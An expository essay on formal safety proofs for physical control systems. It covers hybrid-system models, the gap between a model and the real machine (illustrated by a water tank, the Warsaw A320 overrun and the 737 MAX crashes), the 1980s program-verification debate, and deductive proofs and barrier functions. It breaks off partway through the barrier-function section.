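# Safety certificates for physical systems and the models they assume

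## What a certificate about a machine says

A safety certificate for a physical system is a mathematical object, usually a proof, that shows the system satisfies a safety property and that a computer can check. A safety property is a formal statement of what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming within a given distance of each other, a car hitting the one in front, or a tank overflowing. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and an airborne collision avoidance system among the applications that researchers have verified with a single theorem prover, KeYmaera X. A proof can cover infinitely many possible behaviours, while a test flight shows only what happened once under one set of conditions. But the proof is about a model, meaning equations and rules that stand in for the machine. According to Platzer's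 *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* (2018), the result covers all behaviour of the model and extends to the real implementation only as far as the implementation fits the model.

### Plant, controller and runs

The plant is the physical thing being controlled, such as an aircraft, a car or a tank of water. The controller, now nearly always a program, sends it commands. Sensors carry measurements from the plant to the controller, and actuators (valves, brakes, motors) turn commands into physical effects. The controller works in cycles. The sampling period is the time from one cycle to the next, during which the plant keeps responding to the last command it received.

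Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. In the version that Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the plant is the following car, a radar measures the gap and the speed of the car in front, and the controller outputs an acceleration. The designer can't predict when the driver in front will brake or speed up, so a separate environment model puts limits on outside influences like these. The plant, controller and environment together form the closed loop. Verifying the loop means proving that it meets its specification from every permitted starting state and under every permitted outside influence. A search for a counterexample can show that the design is faulty, but if it finds none, the loop may still violate its specification.

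Models of such machines have to combine the jumps of a computer's decisions with the continuous movement of cars or water. Such a model is called a hybrid system. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan give a heated house as an example. While the heater is on, the room temperature follows one set of differential equations. At five degrees above the reference temperature, the model jumps to its "off" mode and the temperature follows a different set, until the room has cooled to five degrees below the reference and the heater comes on again.

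A run of a hybrid system is one possible history of it, from a starting state through a sequence of jumps and stretches of continuous motion. Most models permit many runs from the same start because their builders deliberately leave choices open. Platzer gives two reasons for this. Nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do, and even where designers know how their own controller decides between braking and accelerating, a model that allows both is easier to handle. In the logic he uses, the formula P → [α]Q means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of the system α. A certificate that proves this formula covers every run of α, which is a mathematical model.

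### From the model to the machine

To get from there to a claim about a machine takes an inference with two premises:

- Premise 1: every run of the model M satisfies the safety property.
- Premise 2: every run of the real machine is a run of M.
- Conclusion: every run of the real machine satisfies the safety property.

The inference is valid. A theorem prover can settle premise 1. Premise 2, the adequacy assumption, is about steel, water and weather, so evidence for it has to come from observing them.

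Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe the same step in other terms. An "abstract guarantee" holds for a model. Combined with an assumption that relates the model to the real system and its surroundings, it yields an "operational guarantee", which holds for the system in operation. They require the assumption to be falsifiable, so their literature survey excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", which no conceivable observation could contradict.

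Premise 2 requires the model to allow everything the machine does, but the model may also allow much that the machine never does. An adequate model can therefore be crude. A model in which the car ahead may brake at any rate up to some maximum predicts traffic poorly, yet it is adequate as long as no car brakes harder than that. But every extra run the model allows must also be safe for premise 1 to hold. If the model lets the car in front stop dead from motorway speed, premise 2 becomes very plausible and premise 1 probably false. Much of the modeller's skill lies in finding a model loose enough to include everything the machine does and tight enough for the proof to succeed.

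### A water tank

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains its method using a tank whose inflow and outflow a computer adjusts. The model fits in a line or two, so each assumption is easy to find.

Write x for the amount of water in the tank and m for the maximum. The controller sets the net flow f, positive when the tank is filling and negative when it is draining. It acts at least once every ε seconds. Between its actions the water obeys x′ = f, which means that the level changes at exactly the rate f. The safety property is 0 ≤ x ≤ m at all times. The controller may pick any flow it likes as long as

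−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The upper limit is the free space divided by the longest time that can pass before the controller acts again.

Suppose that a tank with capacity m = 10 litres holds x = 9.5 litres, and that the controller acts at least once every ε = 1 second. Then (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5, so the controller may let in at most 0.5 litres per second. If it lets in that much for the full second, the level ends at 9.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 10 litres, exactly full, and the next permitted flow is zero or less. If the controller acts early, after 0.4 seconds, the level is 9.7 and the new limit is 0.3, which again leads to 10 litres at worst. In general, the level after t seconds at flow f is x + f·t, which cannot exceed m because f is at most (m − x)/ε and t is at most ε. A cycle that starts with the level between empty and full therefore ends with it in that range, and so does the next cycle. A condition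 that holds after every cycle in this way is called an invariant, and such proofs usually rely on one.

That establishes premise 1 for the tank. The assumptions behind premise 2 all appear in the symbols, although some are not obvious at first.

| Assumption | Where it enters the model | How a real tank could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The tank starts with between 0 and 10 litres in it | The starting condition, 0 ≤ x ≤ m | Someone switches the controller on when the tank is already over-full |
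| The level reading is exact | The rule uses x itself, with no separate symbol for the measurement | The float sticks and shows 9.5 litres when there are 9.8 |
| The flow is exactly what the controller sets | x′ = f | A valve opens too far, or fails |
| The flow changes at once and then stays constant | The controller sets f once per cycle | A valve takes half a second to close |
| No other water comes in or goes out | x′ = f has no further term | Rain, a second pipe, a leak |
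| The controller is never late | t ≤ ε | The computer freezes |
| The tank never holds less than nothing | x ≥ 0 | It cannot |

Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that x′ = f is an idealisation that ignores disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow. They also note that a valve could fail.

Two rows of the table restrict which runs the model includes. The condition t ≤ ε limits how long the water may flow before the controller acts again, so the model has no run in which the controller is late. The certificate therefore assumes that the computer meets its deadlines and does not prove it. The lower half of the safety property, that the level stays at or above zero, also holds only because the model excludes runs in which the level falls below zero. The control rule itself allows the controller to drain an empty tank at one litre per second. This is harmless with water,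 since a real tank cannot go below empty either, but such a restriction would be dangerous if a modeller used it to rule out something that can happen.

The rule for f also shows that a model may allow more than the machine can do. Mitsch and Platzer begin with pipes that can carry at most one litre per second each way, but their final rule has no such upper limit. With an empty tank it permits (10 − 0)/1 = 10 litres per second, ten times what the pipe can deliver. The extra runs are safe, because they too keep the level at or below m. Mitsch and Platzer make the same point about cautious controllers. The proof covers a controller that lets in only half the permitted flow, and one that acts more often than every ε seconds, but not one that acts less often.

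The second row concerns the level reading. The formula uses one letter for both the actual water level in the tank and the level the sensor reports, so it assumes without saying so that the two are the same. Li and colleagues suggest that many analyses take good sensing for granted in this way. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and gave each assumption one or more labels. Modelling accounted for 53.8 per cent of the labels, and sensing and perception together for 8.5 per cent. They interpret the low figure as a sign of unstated assumptions, because hardly any machine can be safe with a sensor that is wrong by an arbitrary amount. The percentages are only a rough guide, since they chose the papers themselves from three research areas.

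Premise 2 concerns the software as much as the water. The certificate covers a rule for choosing f, while the machine runs a compiled program on a chip, perhaps with a filling strategy that the rule does not mention. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in machines of this kind, found few approaches that give continuous evidence from a specification through generated and handwritten code to the behaviour of the binary on real hardware. Engineers can at least address the software half of the problem with more proof, and they can rewrite code that departs from the rule. Mitsch and Platzer see no such route for the physical half, because proving that the real system stays within the model would require an exact description of the real system, which nobody has.

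If premise 2 is false, the certificate does not apply, but the machine may still be safe. Suppose that the tank contains 5 litres, water flows in at 0.5 litres per second, and the computer freezes for three seconds instead of handing over after one. The model has no run like this, but the level reaches only 6.5 litres and the tank does not overflow. The same freeze starting at 9.5 litres would have made it overflow. Mitsch and Platzer therefore call a system outside its verified model "potentially unsafe", since it "no longer has an applicable safety proof".

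The inference also applies to individual runs. If this afternoon's run of the tank was a run of M, then it was safe, whatever happens in later runs. Runtime monitors, which are programs that compare measurements with the model while the machine is working, depend on this.

### Proof, property and model

Imagine a certified tank and a wet floor. The fault can lie in three places.

The proof may be wrong because of an algebra mistake or a bug in the theorem prover, and the model may have an unsafe run after all.

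The safety property may be the wrong one. For example, the designers may have written m = 10 when the tank has an overflow hole at 9.8 litres. A property can also leave out the machine's purpose. A controller that drains the tank and leaves it empty forever satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ m but supplies no water.

Or the model may be inadequate. The proof is sound and the property is what everybody wanted, but it rained.

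*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions for software and calls them the evaluation gap, the requirement gap and the model gap. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, provided that the proof system and the small core of code that checks the proof are correct. It does not narrow the other two, and progress on one of those does not necessarily help with the other. For example, a better account of rainfall will not correct the height of the overflow hole.

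An older division, in Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), has only two parts, "logic doubt" about the reasoning and "epistemic doubt" about what we know of the system and its surroundings. Epistemic doubt covers both the property and the model. Rushby is writing about safety cases, the structured arguments with evidence that developers can submit to a certifying authority. He observes that a formal verification generally takes its premises as given and shows what follows from them, whereas a safety case must also justify the claim that the premises are true of the system. He illustrates this with a formally verified version of the ontological argument, an old philosophical proof that God exists. The proof is formally correct, and most readers respond by examining its premises closely.

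In practice, too, the faults can occur separately. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that let several computers act as one, each with a machine-checked proof. The study found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. In one program, that layer was written for a network that never loses or duplicates messages, but the actual network could do both. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, although they searched for them specifically during a study that took more than eight months. The evidence is limited to three research prototypes, all of them software with no equations of motion. The count also depends on where the researchers looked,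 since they excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect from the two-premise inference, since the proofs held up and most of the bugs came from assumptions about what lay outside them.

Further proofs do not remove this kind of problem. Suppose an engineer adds the effect of water pressure to the tank's equations and proves the new model safe. Premise 2 is now more plausible, but it is still an assumption, now about the new model, and no proof within that model can show that it leaves out nothing important. Krentsel and colleagues argue this for models of open and changing environments in general. They add that real-world testing helps, but that many of the conditions that matter are too numerous, costly, slow or risky to test.

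## Whether a proof can say anything about a physical machine

In the 1980s computer scientists and philosophers disagreed about how much this limit matters. The American Defense Department had spent millions of dollars on program verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, and General Electric hoped to prove that the programs in its washing machines had no bugs. Critics argued that such proofs could not provide the assurance that the word "verification" implies. Most of them wrote about programs in general, but their arguments apply most strongly to programs that control physical things.

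### Smith and the rising Moon

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. In fact, the Moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* reports that a Canadian air marshal needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

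Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof of the warning program would have prevented the alarm. His answer was no, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Programmers build every program on a model of its subject, and every model leaves most of the world out.
- They write the specification, which describes the desired behaviour, in terms of the same model.
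- A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification.
- The proof therefore relates two descriptions to each other. It does not relate either of them to the world.
- Computers act in the world. They land real aircraft and administer real drugs.
- So a program with a proof of correctness may still fail to do what people want.

His everyday example is traffic lights. Some change when a metal detector under the road senses a car, but bicycles contain too little iron to trigger it. He once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the other road's light turned green, because the designers had assumed that vehicles cross faster than that.

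Smith pictures the program, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions correspond to models, called model theory, and program verification grew out of it. Model theory covers the link between the program and the model, but Smith wrote that there was no theory at all of the link between the model and the world. He wanted computer scientists to call what they proved "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since it amounted to agreement between two formal objects of much the same kind.

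He has a separate complaint about specifications. Suppose a program must factor a number C, and its specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a provably correct program may answer 1 and 14. If the programmer then rules out 1, it may answer −1 and −14. This is the problem of the wrong safety property, and more careful thought can often fix it. The Moon case is harder to fix, because the designers of the warning system knew what they wanted but left out something relevant about the sky.

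Smith conceded that proofs are useful, because trying to construct one forces programmers to state their whole model explicitly, and they often find mistakes in the process. But he saw no reason to think this would have led anyone to notice that the model left out the Moon.

### Fetzer's argument

Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are "causal models" of those structures. In his view, a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

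Fetzer's argument depends on the difference between an abstract procedure and a program running on a machine. Adding two numbers is an abstract procedure, and a theorem about it stays true for ever. A program that adds two numbers on a particular chip works by changing voltages in silicon, and whether they change correctly depends on the chip, its power supply and its temperature. People can know how a physical thing behaves only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer called proofs about abstract objects absolute verifications. For physical systems he allowed only relative verifications, which are inconclusive because they depend on assumptions about the system.

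Fetzer's objection goes further than Smith's worry that people will choose a poor model of the computer's surroundings. It would stand even if that model were perfect, because the computer is itself part of the physical world.

He was criticizing Tony Hoare's 1969 claim that people can find out all the consequences of executing a program "by means of purely deductive reasoning" from its text. Hoare's position was less extreme than that suggests. Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), a bibliography of the dispute, quotes Hoare as also saying that once the program, the compiler and the hardware have proofs, confidence in the results is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". That claim is conditional but still optimistic, since the system at Thule failed although its electronics worked.

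### The replies

Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the journal for printing it. They mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field claimed to give an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. They added that researchers had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware as well as to programs in high-level languages.

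Fetzer's reply, printed beneath the letter, was just as rude, but it narrowed the disagreement. He denied having said that verification was useless because it gives no certainty. He wrote that he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. Proofs about compilers and hardware did not answer this objection, because real compilers and hardware are physical too, and proofs about them are relative. In a later online exchange, Fetzer maintained that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

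The logician Jon Barwise (1989) argued in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that if there can be no mathematical truths about physical objects, then program verification is impossible, but so is every other use of mathematics in science. Since applied mathematics exists, whatever makes it possible should make verification possible too.

On Barwise's account, someone who wants to apply mathematics to a physical thing builds a model of it out of numbers, functions or sets and proves theorems about the model. The theorems correspond to facts about the thing to the extent that the model fits it. There is usually no way to prove the fit. People trust a model because it has predicted well, or because they built the thing and understand it, and this gives them justified belief but not certainty. Barwise thought both camps had lost sight of this through what he called the Fallacy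 of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Mathematicians treat the two as the same while they work, which does no harm as long as they separate them again when the proof is finished.

A letter replying to Barwise shows how easily a claim about a theory can be mistaken for one about a physical computer. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring them would not settle anything, because "environment" could mean two things. If it meant the computer's actual surroundings, Fetzer was right. Hoare was right if it meant an abstract object in a theory, but then his result was only as useful as the fit between the theory and the computer.

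On this account Fetzer's argument is sound, but it gives no special reason to distrust programs. Barwise thought that models of computers were more reliable than most, since engineers understand computers well and design them to behave predictably. Lawrence Paulson, who signed one of the critical letters in 1989, still holds a similar view. He argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that, from Newton onwards, proving theorems about the real world has always meant proving theorems about models of it. Fetzer's argument works only against the view that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of functional correctness, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the timing, and whether the verified functions are the ones people wanted.

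In a mailing-list message headed *Fetzer*, Peter Ladkin (2019) shows that it is not strictly correct that nobody can verify a running program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any behaviour satisfies it, so the proof takes one step and holds for a real program on real hardware. But this proof needs no assumptions about the hardware only because the specification rules nothing out. Proving that a program meets a specification that excludes some physical event, such as an overflow, requires a premise about physics.

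By the end, the two sides agreed about the logic. Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert, was one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer. In a later column, which egdaylight quotes in a blog on the history of computing, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had said almost exactly the same thing in 1985.

They still disagreed about how large the gap between model and world is in practice, which depends on what the model describes. Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which also needs a model of the surroundings and the users. He wrote that "modeling the computer, or the solar system, is a piece of cake" compared with modeling a user well, which may have to include what she believes about the program, what she is likely to want, and whether she can use a mouse quickly.

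### Making the thing fit the model

Edward A. Lee, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on such machines, gives a different answer in papers and in his book *Plato and the Nerd* (2017). He accepts that a proof concerns only a model, but thinks scientists and engineers use models in opposite directions. A scientist who finds that a planet departs from the model has to change the model, whereas an engineer who finds that a chip departs from the circuit diagram throws the chip away, because the factory's job is to make silicon that matches the diagram. *Computational Intention*, a paper on the philosophy of computer science, uses the term "direction of governance" for which of the two, model or object, sets the standard.

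Lee points out that people can often make the adequacy assumption true, whereas Smith and Fetzer treat it as something people can only discover to be true or false. If rain might get into the water tank, the modeller can add it to the equations, but the owner can also put a lid on the tank. Similarly, a designer who needs the computer never to be late can choose a processor with predictable timing. Lee has long argued for such processors.

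His answer has limits, some of which he acknowledges. A factory can match its product to a model only within tolerances and under stated conditions, and somebody has to measure whether it has succeeded. A chip that works as a perfect logic circuit at room temperature stops doing so when it gets hot enough. The engineer also builds only some of the things the proof is about. Parts of the surroundings can be designed too, since airlines can train pilots and airports can cut drainage grooves into runways, but the wind cannot.

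### Specification, knowledge and requirement

To apply any of this to an actual machine, one has to separate the sentences that engineers can make true by programming from the sentences that have to be true already. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a scheme for doing so in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). It has three parts:

- R, the requirement, states what people want to be true in the world.
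- S, the specification, states how the machine is to behave, and mentions only what the machine can sense or do.
- K, the domain knowledge, states what is true of the world whether or not anybody builds the machine.

The condition S, K ⊢ R means that R can be proved from S and K. Zave and Jackson also want someone to check each sentence of K against the world and to prove that S and K do not contradict each other. The consistency proof is needed because any statement, including R, follows from contradictory premises.

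The water tank shows why the separation is useful. The controller has access only to a reading of the level, so S can limit the flow only according to that reading. To prove R, the modeller therefore has to state in K that "the reading equals the level", an assumption that the formula for the tank left unstated.

It also locates the fault at Thule. R required the station to report an attack only when missiles were coming, and S required it to report one when echoes of a certain kind arrived. Deriving R from S requires a sentence in K such as "only missiles return echoes of this kind". The proof is trivial with that sentence, but the sentence was false when the Moon rose, because the Moon returned such echoes too.

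### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. These facts come from the Polish accident commission's 1994 report.

After landing, an airliner slows down using spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand, killing all 223 people on board, after a reverser deployed in flight. The A320's software therefore kept both systems locked until it received signs that the aircraft was on the ground. It released the spoilers if each of the two main landing-gear legs carried at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots. It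 released the reversers only if both legs carried that load.

The crew had a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also expected a crosswind and came down with the right wing low, but the wind had turned and was behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the left leg carried no load, and the right wheels were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, and did not turn fast enough. So the spoilers and reversers stayed locked until the aircraft had used more than half the runway. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after that.

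The designers had two requirements, and each needs its own sentence of K:

| Requirement | Sentence of K that the proof needs | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilers and reversers never deploy in the air | In the air, the legs carry no such load and the wheels do not turn that fast | True |
| The pilots can use them once the aircraft has landed | Once the aircraft has landed, both legs carry 6.3 tonnes or, for the spoilers alone, the wheels turn fast enough | False for nine seconds |

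Both requirements could have been proved from S and K in very few steps. The software met its specification throughout the landing, but a premise about how aircraft touch down was false. A careful reader might have objected to that premise, since pilots do land on one wheel and everybody in aviation knew about aquaplaning. Lowering the software's threshold makes the sentence in the second row true of more landings, but it also makes it easier for a disturbance in the air to unlock the reversers.

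The false sentence explains only part of the accident. The Polish commission named the crew's decisions after the wind-shear warning as the cause and the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. An aircraft that landed more slowly and nearer the start of the runway would have stopped in time despite the nine-second delay.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted if a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. If the pilots reversed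 the movement with the trim switches on their control columns and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they had finished. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Such a function must leave the crew able to control the aircraft even when something fails. This is easy to derive if K contains the sentence "the sensor is right", but no engineer would put that sentence into K without qualification, because sensors break. Boeing's safety assessment also relied on assumptions about pilots. According to the American National Transportation Safety Board, which reviewed the assessment in 2019, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement of the stabiliser, immediately trim against it, and follow the memorised procedure for such cases, which ends with switching off the electric trim. On that basis Boeing rated the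 hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

These sentences would also have been enough for a proof. If the crew reverse each movement completely, the stabiliser is never more than 2.5 degrees from where they want it, however often MCAS acts. But the conclusion depends on the reversal being complete. If a crew take back only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, they lose one degree per cycle, and after four cycles the stabiliser is four degrees out.

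Something like this happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. One sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people, the crew did switch off the electric trim, but then they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

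The sentence about pilots was plausible, and it was true of at least one flight. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the trim and landed safely. The Indonesian report notes that Boeing's assumptions agreed with industry guidelines. But they proved false in a cockpit full of other alarms. The faulty sensor also set off a continuous stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments show different speeds and heights. The Safety Board found that Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving only the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that would also set off the alarms. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Barwise's point about users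 applies to pilots too, with much more serious consequences.

### What is left of the sceptical argument

Smith and Fetzer were right that no proof can establish K. At Thule, at Warsaw and in the two MAX crashes, R followed from S and K, but a premise was wrong, so machine-checking that step would not have made the systems safer. Michael Jackson, quoted by egdaylight, wrote that where a computer controls part of the material world, formal reasoning "can demonstrate the presence of error, but never its absence".

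Engineers can still learn about the machine from such proofs, because in each of these cases the proof fails without the false assumption. An engineer who tried to derive the second Warsaw requirement from the software rules alone would have been stuck until she wrote down that an aircraft on the runway always has its weight on both legs or its wheels turning. Because a theorem prover uses only stated premises, it shows exactly which K a given design needs, but people still have to find out whether K is true. This helps less than it may seem to, because an assumption can be written down, as Boeing's about pilots was, and still go unquestioned.

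The K that a proof needs also depends on the design, and a different S may need a weaker K. In the version of the 737 MAX that the American aviation regulator allowed to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and did nothing if they disagreed. It acted only once each time the angle became too steep, and the pilots could always overpower it with the control column. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator. A proof about the new design would still need an assumption about what pilots do, but it would no longer have to assume that a startled crew will diagnose a runaway stabiliser within a few seconds and undo every movement in full.

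## How the certificates are constructed

Engineers mainly use deductive proof, barrier functions and reachability analysis to prove that every run of a model is safe. All three need the equations of the plant, which belong to Zave and Jackson's K, and each uses them at a specific step. If the equations describe the plant incorrectly, the error enters the certificate at that step. The water tank is simple enough to show where this happens.

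### Deductive proof

The theorem prover KeYmaera X works in differential dynamic logic, Platzer's formal language for statements about hybrid systems. A model in this language is a short program that contains differential equations as well as ordinary commands. Mitsch and Platzer write the claim that the tank never overflows as one formula. With a name for each of the four commands in its program, it looks like this:

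0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [(choose ; test ; reset ; flow)∗] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

It has the form precondition → [program] postcondition. The parts mean the following:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → | If the level starts between empty and full, and the longest time between control actions is positive, then |
| [ … ] | after every run of the program in the brackets |
| choose: f := ∗ | f takes any value at all |
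| test: ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε) | Only runs in which f lies within these limits continue |
| reset: t := 0 | A stopwatch starts from zero |
| flow: {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} | The level changes at rate f and the stopwatch runs, for any length of time during which both conditions after the & are true |
| ( … )∗ | The cycle repeats any number of times, including none |
| (0 ≤ x ≤ m) | the level is between empty and full |

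Nobody can check the runs one by one, because there are infinitely many flows and no limit on the number of cycles. The logic has a rule for loops that avoids this. The engineer proposes an invariant J and proves three statements:

- J is true at the start.
- If J is true before a cycle, it is true after the cycle.
- J implies the safety property.

For the tank, J can be the safety property itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, so the statements about the start and about safety are trivial and only the cycle needs work. The proof assumes 0 ≤ x ≤ m and, because of the test, f ≤ (m − x)/ε. KeYmaera X then applies a rule that replaces the differential equation with its solution, which gives the level after t seconds as x + f·t. This step brings the plant into the proof. The arithmetic already worked through for the tank shows that x + f·t never exceeds m. The other half of J, x ≥ 0, follows directly from the condition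 after the &, without the equation x′ = f.

Suppose that rain adds 0.1 litres per second. The true equation is then x′ = f + 0.1, and a tank that starts at 9.5 litres with f = 0.5 holds 10.1 litres after a second. The proof would fail with the true equation, but it succeeds with x′ = f, and the prover does not compare either equation with a real tank. Platzer illustrates this with a model of a bouncing ball that KeYmaera X can prove safe. Renaming the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it again does not make any car safer.

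The ball also shows that the safety property is not always an invariant. Suppose that a ball falls from height H and loses no speed when it bounces. The claim is that its height x stays between 0 and H. This can't serve as J, because a ball at height H that is moving upwards satisfies it and breaks it a moment later. The proof needs a condition that links height to speed v, with g for gravity:

2gx = 2gH − v².

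This condition expresses the conservation of energy. A person or a program has to find such a condition. The proof that it stays true compares rates of change instead of solving the equations of motion, x′ = v and v′ = −g. The left side changes at the rate 2g·v, and the right side at −2v·(−g), which is the same. Two quantities that start equal and change at the same rate stay equal. This technique, called a differential invariant, matters because the equations of most machines have no solution that anyone can write down. The proof still depends on the plant, but through its rates of change.

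Platzer's first version of the claim about the ball is false, although it looks obvious. Somebody might throw the ball upwards, or it might leave the floor faster than it hit. The proof works once he assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards, and that the ball keeps exactly its speed at each bounce. He chose the last assumption because it simplifies the algebra, and he points out that no real ball satisfies it, so the theorem is correct but doesn't apply to any real bouncing ball.

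A finished proof of this kind is very reliable as a proof. KeYmaera X's theorems depend on the correctness of fewer than 2,000 lines of its code. The much larger part that searches for proofs can fail to find one, but it can't make a false formula pass. The main exception is the arithmetic at the end, which KeYmaera X normally gives to Mathematica or Z3. Algorithms can decide every formula of this arithmetic, but the time they need can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". Platzer calls faster methods for nonlinear arithmetic an important future challenge. In practice, a proof of a true formula gets stuck because nobody has found the invariant or because the arithmetic takes too long.

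### Barrier functions

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a method in which one function of the state does most of the work. For a plant x′ = F(x), they look for a function B that meets three conditions:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- Wherever B is zero, it does not increase as the plant moves, so (∂B/∂x)·F(x) ≤ 0.

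The states where B equals zero form the barrier. A run starts where B is zero or negative and would have to cross the barrier to reach an unsafe state, but B is not increasing there. The plant's equations, F, appear in the condition on B's rate of change, but this method doesn't require solving them or working out where the system goes. Prajna and Jadbabaie also include outside disturbances in F and require the inequality to hold for every disturbance in a given range. For a hybrid system, they use one function for each mode and require that no jump between modes carries the system from a state where the function is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

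Their theorem needs one more condition. Suppose a point starts at −1 and moves right at speed 1, and the position 1 is unsafe. If B is x³, then B is −1 at the start and 1 at the unsafe position, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero where B is zero. All three conditions hold, yet the point reaches the unsafe position after two seconds. This happens because x³ is flat at zero, so the condition on its rate of change there does not restrict the motion. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, rule this out by requiring the function to have a nonzero slope on the barrier. They note that an earlier paper on the subject did not state this requirement, although its proof relied on a theorem that needs it. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the requirement part of the definition. Better measurements of the plant would not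 reveal this kind of error, because it lies in the proof.

Prajna and Jadbabaie let a computer search for B when the plant's equations are polynomials. If the computer can write an expression as a sum of squares of polynomials, it has proved that the expression is never negative. The search solves for a square matrix, which has 28 rows for an expression of degree 4 in six variables and 231 rows in twenty variables. The matrix grows moderately with the number of variables if the degree stays fixed, but at degree 8, twenty variables need 10,626 rows. A failed search doesn't rule out a certificate, because a function of higher degree might have worked.

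The search is easiest if B must not increase anywhere, instead of only on the barrier. This stricter condition avoids the flaw in the x³ example, but it can be much too strict. With B = x − m, it would forbid every positive flow, so nobody could fill the tank.

Control barrier functions deal with this. Ames and colleagues reverse the sign, so that h(x) ≥ 0 defines the safe states and h measures the remaining margin. The plant is now x′ = F(x, u), where u is the command. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state there is an available command for which

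h′ ≥ −α(h),

where h′ is the rate of change of h along the plant's motion, (∂h/∂x)·F(x, u), and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ. The plant enters in the calculation of h′.

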